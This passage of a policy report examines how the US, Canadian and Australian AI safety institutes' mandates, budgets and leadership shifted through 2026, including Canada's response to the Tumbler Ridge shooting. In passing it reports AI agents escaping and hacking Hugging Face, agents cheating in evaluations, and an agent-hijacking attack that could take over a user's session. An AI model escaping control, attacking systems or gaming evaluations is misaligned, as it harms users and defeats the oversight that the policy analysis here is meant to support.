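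A statute would also affect how easily the mandate could drift. Parliament would have to specify which models the institute may demand access to and for what purpose, and the first gap the committee lists is that acceptable harms have not been defined. If the law allowed access only for work on catastrophic risk, a minister could no longer redirect that power to companion chatbots just by giving a speech. If it used the broad 2023 definition of safety, the institute would face expectations about bias, privacy and mental health that its technical staff of just over a hundred could not meet.

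Burnham did not settle the matter on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for an international agreement under which humans keep control of AI, developers report incidents quickly and independent experts can check how developers manage risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories. The government asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, again on a voluntary basis. It also tasked the institute with publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

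## The United States: renamed twice, short of money and no longer publishing

The US centre has always been much smaller than the UK institute, though the two still test some models together. Since 2025 the Trump administration has renamed the centre twice, and the centre has lost two directors in four months. Its mandate has moved toward national security and competition with China, mostly before the incidents of 2026. Everyday harms had a small place in the original plan and have almost none now. In June 2026 the administration also stopped the centre from publishing assessments of AI models, but the halt was shorter and narrower than most reports suggest.

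### The mandate under three names

The body began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's NIST. President Joe Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that covered workers, consumers and civil rights as well as weapons. The department gave the institute narrower tasks: developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing methods for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for studying both new risks and known harms. Authentication was the task closest to everyday harms, because it helps people recognise deepfakes.

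In practice the institute worked mostly on dangerous capabilities. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. Staff also ran pre-deployment tests with the UK institute. Kelly left after a year, soon after Donald Trump returned to office.

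The first reported change to the mandate came in March 2025, when *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. The new text reportedly dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills partners should bring, removed work on authenticating content, and asked partners to reduce "ideological bias" in models. The Commerce Department did not mention this agreement when it announced a larger overhaul three months later, so the exact wording rests on *Wired*'s account. That account is consistent with the centre's later mandate, which includes neither fairness nor content authentication.

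On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. The centre stayed inside NIST and, according to the department's announcement (reproduced by SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation), would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

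Lutnick kept the work on weapons and hacking. The centre was to seek voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", wording that remains on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But he also added tasks that have little to do with safety as it was understood in 2023. Staff had to compare American models with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for back doors and foreign influence in them. They also had to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards.

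Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He was right about weapons and cyberattacks, but the new list left out loss of control, which Peter Kyle had explicitly kept in the UK institute's remit four months earlier. In June 2025 an official could still have argued that nobody had demonstrated that risk. That argument became much weaker after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the wording has not changed.

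A month after the renaming, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre more tasks. IFP, a Washington think tank, sorts them into four groups: bringing frontier expertise into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring new models, and sharing the results with industry and international bodies. The tasks are not legally binding, because the plan uses "should" instead of "shall". One task concerns AI incidents. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quotes the plan's aim of limiting damage to "critical services or infrastructure" when AI systems fail. That would cover damage to a hospital network but not a chatbot's harm to a teenager. The plan also told NIST to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its general framework for managing AI risk.

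The centre got its third name when the whole government changed its vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and agencies began to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. NASA retitled a 2024 introductory web page, now Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*. By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the administration uses "super intelligence" for any commercial AI.

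The centre's duties barely changed with its latest name. The current text replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout and refers to NIST staff where the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in work on voluntary standards. The main change to the centre's mandate came in 2025. No scandal or attack prompted that change, which Lutnick explained in terms of regulation and innovation.

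### What the centre works on

By spring 2026 the centre had testing agreements with developers including xAI, Google and Microsoft. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about those three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements may well have continued, since two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

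The centre's security tests with OpenAI found two new vulnerabilities in the company's AI agent, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's engineers first thought other safeguards made the flaws useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined them with agent hijacking, a technique that corrupts the information an agent works from. Together, these would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate its user on any website where that user had logged in. UK AISI did similar work alongside the centre and credits OpenAI and Anthropic with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

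Transformer notes that OpenAI's recent documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. Companies decide what goes into such documents, and the centre may have reported problems privately. Still, this is a poor result for a centre in the same country as the leading developers.

Evaluations of Chinese models are the centre's most visible work. It has assessed at least six releases since 2025: a group of DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All of these are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was the most capable yet from a Chinese company. The centre tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, which reported that the model trailed the leading closed American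 models in cyber capability.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of what these studies cover. It evaluates a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It puts the model's general ability level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before, and its hacking ability level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. The researchers also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models they tested, but it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. They added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

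Such a study serves two purposes. The tests belong to the centre's original subject, because a model that helps people write exploits is a security risk whoever built it. The accompanying chart of American and Chinese progress mainly helps officials who want to know which country is ahead. The centre would probably test different models if risk were its only concern, because the most capable systems, and therefore many of the most dangerous, are American.

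The rest of the published work is about standards and measurement. NIST lists an initiative to help AI agents operate securely and work together, an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, and a paper on the statistics of model testing. Staff have also written about agents that cheat in evaluations. In autumn 2026, after AI agents had escaped that summer, the centre published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. This is effectively work on loss of control, though the centre does not call it that. It suggests that the escapes pushed the centre toward frontier risk, even though its mandate does not mention it.

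The newest item, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November. In it, the centre asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies.

Hardly any of this concerns everyday harms. NIST's list has about 20 entries from November 2024 to November 2026, and none is mainly about fraud, sexualised images, biased decisions or mental health, though a few come close. The flaw in OpenAI's agent could have hurt an ordinary customer, and a review of how organisations monitor AI after release could help catch many kinds of harm. The centre's technical teams follow the same pattern. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* counts six in April 2026, including teams for agent security, cyber, and chemistry and biology. Americans have instead taken complaints about chatbots and children to courts, regulators and state attorneys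 general.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but the White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that "many believe" this explanation. The administration has not confirmed it.

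Chris Fall took over later that month. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to Mitchell's report for the Daily Signal (2026), and so had better political credentials than Burns. But Fall soon resigned. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July (Axios, 2026) and gave no reason (Quartz, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, also took charge of the centre, which still had no permanent head in November.

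The turnover probably affected the centre's influence more than its testing. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, formerly head of model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. The staff could carry on testing without a director, but they had nobody senior in a secure position to speak for them when the White House was deciding what to do about particular models that summer. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of the disputed models days before the model went offline, and the results had little effect on the decision.

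### A partial halt to publication

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. An executive order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June, handed classified testing of AI's cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Officials may have wanted to keep sensitive results secret while they set up the new process, but they have not publicly given a reason.

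One of the first objections came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains his letter of 30 June, which asks the White House to let the centre publish as far as possible. His argument was mostly about competition. He said that public reports on the security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them, and that open results helped other researchers build better tests.

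Publication resumed, at least in part, on 17 July, when NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment that the centre had finished on 8 July. The complete halt therefore lasted less than seven weeks. The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assessments, the incident practices and the uplift draft followed. On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which by then was wrong as a general statement.

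Khanna made a more precise complaint on 13 August, that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 results contains nothing on either subject. NIST's list also includes no assessments of American models since the joint tests with the UK under Biden, apart from accounts of security work with the companies. The June order cannot explain that gap, which began a year and a half before the order. Although the centre has tested American systems, it has published how well Z.ai's safeguards perform but not how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's do.

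This makes the work programme harder to judge. The centre appears preoccupied with China in its publications, but its unpublished work may consist largely of testing American frontier models for weapons and hacking risks. If so, it has drifted less toward industrial competition than its publications suggest.

### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, described a plan to transfer three senior officials from the centre. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press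 that the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics fear that political appointees will now shape findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or bury those that embarrass technology companies. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check that they comply. If the centre does the checking, its staff will answer to the people who negotiated the pact.

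Supporters of the move argue that staff close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of the summer partly support this argument. In the Commerce Department, the centre had some independence but was largely ignored by senior officials.

The October plan also reduced the centre's independence less than it appears to, because the centre had little left. The White House had already removed one director while the centre reported only to Commerce. According to The Information's report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April to help manage the centre, and Budd addressed the June letter about publication to those two rather than to Lutnick.

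Even so, the move carries a risk for the mandate, because an informal reporting line leaves no official text to compare with an earlier one. Kratsios could redirect half the staff to a presidential priority without Congress or the public knowing, and the next administration could do the same for a different priority, possibly everyday harms.

### The money

Sources give different figures for the centre's budget because some include part of a loan. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress provided $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. According to IFP, the loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Adding half of it to the appropriation gives the $15 million that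 IFP and Transformer use.

The comparison with the UK also depends on whether the loan is counted. The UK institute has £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times the US appropriation, or 5.7 times the total with the loan. The Associated Press left out the loan when it put the US centre's funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer included it in its figure of "almost six times". The higher ratio better reflects the present, because the loan was not due to extend beyond fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Neither ratio includes the extra £120 million that the British government announced in October.

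| Sum per year | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre's appropriation, fiscal years 2024 to 2026 |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of the technology loan |
| $20 million | The level in the AI Security and Innovation Act |
| $27 million | The White House's request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for carrying out every Action Plan task on AI readiness |
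| About $86 million | The UK institute's current budget |
| $100 million | The level in the draft Great American AI Act |

IFP estimated the staff each task would need and allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. That came to $52 million for the four groups of tasks. Computing power, contractors, managers and support staff brought the total to as much as $84 million. At the same cost per head, $10 million pays for about 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre, which could run basic evaluations but would have to drop many secondary tasks, would cost $26 million. The White House's request for 2027 is slightly higher, which suggests that it also considers the current budget too small.

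IFP wants the centre to grow, and the estimate assumes it should do everything the Action Plan lists. A body that only tested frontier models for catastrophic risk would need less. But Lutnick and the Action Plan have also given the small staff standards diplomacy and studies of foreign competition, and the appropriation has not risen to pay for them. Unless somebody else pays, each of those tasks takes time from the tests the centre was founded to run. The mandate could therefore displace work on catastrophic risk even though the added tasks do not concern everyday harms.

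### What Congress might change

No statute fixes the centre's duties, so a commerce secretary can rewrite them, as Lutnick did. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The draft published as House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

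Most of the duties in the draft match what the centre already does. Its director would arrange voluntary agreements, test American and foreign frontier systems, and support standards. The draft would add nuclear and radiological threats, as well as classified testing, which the present mandate does not cover. The director would also gain a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This access could matter more to the centre than the money, because officials bypassed it in the summer.

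On other points the bill would change little:

- **Publication:** the director "may" release evaluations, so the administration could order another halt. Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it.
- **Leadership:** the commerce secretary would appoint the director, without a fixed term or any protection from removal. Burns could have lost the job just as quickly under this law.
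- **Powers:** the centre would have no authority to regulate, and governments at every level could not use the information companies gave it to regulate them.
- **Money:** the bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. The whole section would expire after five years.

The draft would let the centre hire up to 15 experts outside the usual civil-service pay rules. This could help with recruitment, which Kratsios described as difficult at a House hearing in July, where he also endorsed more resources for the centre.

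Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that sum at the committee's June session, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much was needed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources attributed the bill's lower figure to a procedural rule that kept the committee from going above $20 million.

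The $100 million also appears in the Great American AI Act, a much larger draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. Licensing would give the centre a power that companies care about and bring it much closer to being a regulator. Most Democrats rejected the draft's limits on state AI laws, and by July the bill had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

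At the July hearing, Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed that week, as proof that the centre's work was urgent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening event could suddenly produce the support needed to strengthen the centre, a pattern he called "punctuated equilibria". So far the attack has led to speeches supporting the centre but not to a larger appropriation.

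The bill is drafted loosely enough that the centre could still work on everyday harms. It would measure AI risks "including national security risks and economic security risks", and the director could assess any AI system judged relevant. A future director could read that to cover fraud or companion chatbots without asking Congress. But the duties the bill names all concern security and competition, and on $20 million a year the director would have to move staff from other work to study chatbots.

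## Canada: the safety institute after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. Within weeks, Canada's AI minister gave the country's safety institute a task arising from the case. This is the most direct test of whether a prominent incident can divert an AI safety institute from work on catastrophic risk.

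So far, the task seems to have done little to divert the institute from its other work. The institute has published nothing about the task, and ministers have since promised it more money for other work and proposed a new regulator for chatbots. But the institute reveals so little about its staff that it is hard to rule out a temporary diversion.

### A broad mandate and a small budget

François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, about a twelfth of the UK institute's current budget at C$1.85 to the pound. The government's announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), gave disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of possible AI misuse. It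 also quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted "robust safety guarantees" for frontier models.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced systems. Its website lists among these risks synthetic content, "including impersonation and fraud", and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. The launch announcement did not mention fraud, but by July 2025 the institute had published a research agenda on synthetic content. It also leads the international network's work on the subject with Australia. The institute's work therefore covered deepfakes and the scams that rely on them well before the shooting.

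Some experts worried about this breadth before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A month after the launch, *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) welcomed the institute but asked whether it would give priority to the most serious risks from the next generation of AI.

The institute mainly funds and coordinates research. A small part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, handles policy and relations with other countries. Most of the research happens elsewhere, in two streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) awards grants to academics who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, the government's main research body, carries out projects the government chooses.

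A minister can therefore add a project to the government's stream fairly easily. Redirecting the academics would be much harder, because CIFAR has already awarded them money for particular research.

The best description of the work before the shooting is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament. By late 2025 the institute had started or joined:

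- **Ten Catalyst grants** through CIFAR, announced in June 2025, on misinformation, models aligned with human values, and the safety of AI in real-world use.
- **Two Solution Networks**, which are longer CIFAR collaborations, launched in November 2025. One deals with synthetic content in the justice system, and the other with AI that works badly for speakers of minority dialects.
- **Thirteen government-directed projects**, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models.
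- **International work**, including C$1 million for alignment research with the UK institute, and joint tests of models in several languages, for which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

Both Solution Networks concern everyday harms. The one on dialects studies bias, which British ministers had removed from their institute's remit nine months earlier. The Canadian programme also covered frontier risk in its work on agents and alignment, but frontier risk never dominated there as it did in the early British programme.

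### How the case reached the institute

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system detected the future shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers banned the account for breaking the company's rules but did not alert the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The user also had a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

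On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shot dead eight people, six of them children, and then killed herself. The *Wall Street Journal* later revealed the ban. Solomon met senior OpenAI staff on 24 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that he said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures.

In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and local helplines for users in distress. The company had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

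In early March Solomon had a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to apply the new criteria to old cases as well, though a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI would also write a report on its new systems for identifying "high-risk offenders and repeat policy violators". Solomon planned to ask the institute to examine the report and advise his office.

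The institute's job had been to study advanced AI systems, but now it also had to judge how one company handled dangerous customers. It got this task partly because Canada had no regulator responsible for chatbot safety. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, still pending when the government launched the institute, never became law.

### A report with no public trace

Descriptions of the institute's task varied. In March Solomon spoke of reviewing a report by OpenAI. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the government also said the institute would examine the company's model. At a Liberal party convention on 10 April, Solomon promised "We will get accountability" and said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report.

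Twenty days later, Solomon was more cautious, and the earlier announcement of full access proved premature. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026) reports that the institute was still settling what it would receive, including sensitive information about algorithms. He described the talks as "probably a little beyond negotiating the info".

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a finished report. Solomon's remarks on 30 April appear to be the last public statement about its progress. In July the institute's website had a single blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, and nothing about OpenAI. The institute may have advised Solomon privately, as he originally planned, or the review may have lapsed. Either way, Canadians have no independent finding on whether OpenAI's changes work.

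The delay is another example of the weakness of voluntary access, since the institute had no legal right to OpenAI's records. The Question Period briefing mentions a research and testing agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, but none with OpenAI, so officials may have had no existing arrangement to build on. Solomon had some leverage because he could threaten legislation, and he had told the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down". But on 30 April he also said ministers needed to see the information before they could regulate, which gave OpenAI little reason to hurry.

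### Judging police referrals and testing models

Reviewing a company's rules for calling the police has little in common with the tests governments set up these institutes to run. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes one such test, which the US and UK institutes carried out together in 2024. Tests like this require engineers who can get the best performance out of a model, and specialists in fields such as hacking or biology who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

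A reviewer of OpenAI's protocols would examine records of flagged conversations, the instructions given to human reviewers, their decisions, and what the users did afterwards, instead of test scores. This work also requires different skills from testing. OpenAI consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement when revising its criteria. A government review would probably also need a privacy lawyer and someone who knows what the police can do with a vague warning.

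Technical skill alone would not settle the matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 million Canadians use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning an attack. An automated filter flags 18 of the 20, but also one in every thousand harmless users, or about 10,000 people, who might be novelists, gamers or angry teenagers. Human reviewers must then choose whom to report, under either a strict rule or a loose one.

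| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported to police | 6 | 15 |
| Attackers missed | 14 | 5 |
| Harmless people reported | 50 | 1,000 |

The loose rule catches nine more attackers but also reports 950 more harmless people, or over 100 for each additional attacker. A statistician can estimate these numbers, but whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how seriously one takes a police visit to an innocent person and whether the police could properly follow up a thousand reports. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy. He compared them to having Google monitor and report on people's emails.

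The Tumbler Ridge case seems to have been mainly about this kind of judgement. The automated system flagged the account, and people then decided not to call the police. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called it "fundamentally a human error", but said this did not diminish OpenAI's responsibility. If he is right, no test of the model before release would have made a difference.

Part of the case could still belong to an AI safety institute. By early March OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government, so nobody outside the company could judge whether ChatGPT had calmed the user or encouraged her. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected Geist's comparison with email because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Evaluators could study these tendencies by posing as violent users in long conversations and scoring the replies. This work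 would resemble the UK institute's research on sycophancy and would suit the Canadian institute better than a review of police referrals.

The institute's research priorities for 2025–26 were assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and interact with the real world, and making them safer. A study of ChatGPT's replies would fit these priorities easily, but a review of how people at OpenAI made decisions would fit only loosely, and the federal police or a privacy regulator would have more relevant experience. It is not publicly known who worked on the review or whether the institute brought in outside experts.

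### A further C$50 million, for other work

Any permanent change to the institute's mandate after the shooting would be clearest in the national AI strategy that Solomon released on 4 June, less than four months later. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises the institute a further C$50 million to expand its capacity to track emerging AI risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of models. The commitment does not mention police referrals, violent users or OpenAI.

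Ministers did respond to everyday harms in the strategy, but mostly through means other than the institute. They promised new online safety and privacy laws, including legal tools against deepfakes and rules to make conversations with chatbots safe. The police and intelligence agencies would help prevent fraud and extortion. Ministers separately committed to work with frontier AI companies on cyber and national security threats, again without naming the institute, though it may well take part.

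The strategy gives no period for spending the new money. If the institute spent it over five years on top of the original sum, its average budget would double to C$20 million a year, still far below the UK institute's. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports that the same strategy also included C$130 million to commercialise AI research, more than two and a half times the safety institute's share.

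It is unclear whether the shooting helped secure the extra funding. Ministers may have planned the increase anyway, since the strategy was long awaited and drew on more than 11,000 public submissions and a task force of 28 experts. But the minister had just presented the institute as his source of expertise on OpenAI, so it would have been awkward to give it no more money. If the case did influence the budget, public anger over an everyday harm helped increase funding for general research on AI risk.

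The government wants a new Canada Trusted AI Certification scheme to help people choose trustworthy products. Ministers have not named the institute to set the requirements for the label. If they do, its evaluators could end up checking commercial software, which would move the institute toward industrial policy and could eventually take time from its other work.

### A regulator for chatbots

On 10 June, six days after the strategy, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would bar under-16s from having social media accounts, with possible exemptions for platforms that have good safeguards. It would also regulate AI chatbots. The Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, sets out three main duties for chatbot companies. They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot sends harmful content, reduce the risk that it behaves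 harmfully, and take emergency measures in a crisis. A crisis could involve self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties. It could audit companies, order them to comply and penalise them if they refused, none of which the institute can do. Companies would have to publish plans showing how they meet their obligations. The commission would assess those plans, research best practice and advise companies on reducing risk. Much of what Solomon asked the institute to do in March would therefore become the ordinary work of a regulator, though the summary does not mention the institute.

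The shooting probably influenced the chatbot provisions in the online harms bill, C-34, although the bill's origins are older. As late as 30 April the government had not decided whether the bill would cover chatbots, but by June it had decided to include them. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) describes C-34 as the third attempt at such legislation, after a failed consultation in 2021 and an earlier bill that died before the 2025 election. Ministers were already preparing most of the law, and the shooting gave them a strong reason to extend it.

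The bill does not make clear when a company must call the police. Its text refers to "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations", which might mean showing a helpline number or reporting a user. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the federal online safety bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province had sought (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, she asked Ottawa to amend the criminal law to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

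The commission does not exist yet. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Miller defended the bill there and cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of online hate having real consequences. Until Parliament passes the bill and the commission has hired its staff, a minister who wants technical advice about a chatbot has few sources besides the institute.

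### The institute before and after

By autumn, ministers had turned their attention toward frontier risk. On 21 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of frontier AI models. The next day, amid worldwide alarm about AI, Solomon discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that the board would evaluate models before their release.

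The institute's own work with Britain followed the same direction. On 13 October the two countries renewed their partnership (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The institutes are to regularly exchange information about frontier capabilities and risks, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The agreement also covers technical standards and "societal resilience", but does not list protecting chatbot users among its priorities.

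| | Before the shooting | After the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Money | C$50 million over five years | A further C$50 million, with no period given |
| New official tasks | – | Advice on OpenAI's protocols; tracking emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations |
| Research through CIFAR | Ten Catalyst grants and two Solution Networks | No list of awards on the institute's website in July 2026 |
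| Government-directed projects | 13 by late 2025 | No count on the website |
| Work with the UK | C$1 million for alignment research | Renewed partnership centred on frontier AI |
| Staff | No public figure | No public figure |

The shooting most likely added a short-lived task and displaced little or no frontier research. Of the steps by which an incident can change an institute's work, the case clearly included public attention and a minister's request. Some officials then presumably left other work to negotiate with OpenAI. But the June funding did not make the review a permanent duty, and there is no public sign that the institute has recruited specialists in violence or mental health.

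The institute's structure probably helped, because academics with CIFAR grants could continue their projects regardless of what Solomon told the press. Officials in Ottawa would have done most of the review. Their normal work includes arranging joint tests and agreements with other institutes, and some of it may have been delayed if a few of them spent the spring on OpenAI. Nobody outside the department can check this without staff numbers or a dated list of projects from 2026.

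The institute also had little frontier research to displace. The C$1 million for alignment is 2% of its initial budget. It does further work on agents and model evaluation, but the government has not published what that costs. A similar request could displace more research at a larger and more specialised institute, so the Canadian case is only modest evidence about what would happen in London.

How the institute spends the second C$50 million will reveal more about its priorities than the OpenAI review. In November Solomon still spoke of both kinds of danger. *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) quotes him as giving first priority to the safety of Canadians and "our kids", along with privacy and data. The strategy's tasks allow either emphasis.

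## Australia: an institute given both tasks from the start

Australia founded its AI safety institute two years after the UK, and ministers told it from the start to address both advanced models and everyday harms. It can therefore focus almost entirely on one without breaching its mandate. So far, most of its known work is on frontier AI, and ministers have given responsibility for most everyday harms to other parts of government.

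### From mandatory guardrails to an institute

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Australia promised to advance the science of AI safety. It then joined the international network without an institute of its own. Its main plan at home was regulation. The Australian Government (2024) consulted until October that year on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, under Ed Husic, then industry minister. Husic lost the post in a reshuffle in May 2025, and the government later abandoned the proposal.

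By then the public argument was largely about harms that Australians could already see. In *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, cited figures showing that 56% of Australian teenagers had come across deepfakes by 2024, and warned of chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts. She noted that institutes abroad tended to concentrate on long-term dangers, and wanted Australia's to cover present harms as well. The institute would test whether a new model could help create chemical weapons and track whether AI tools were playing a part in more suicides.

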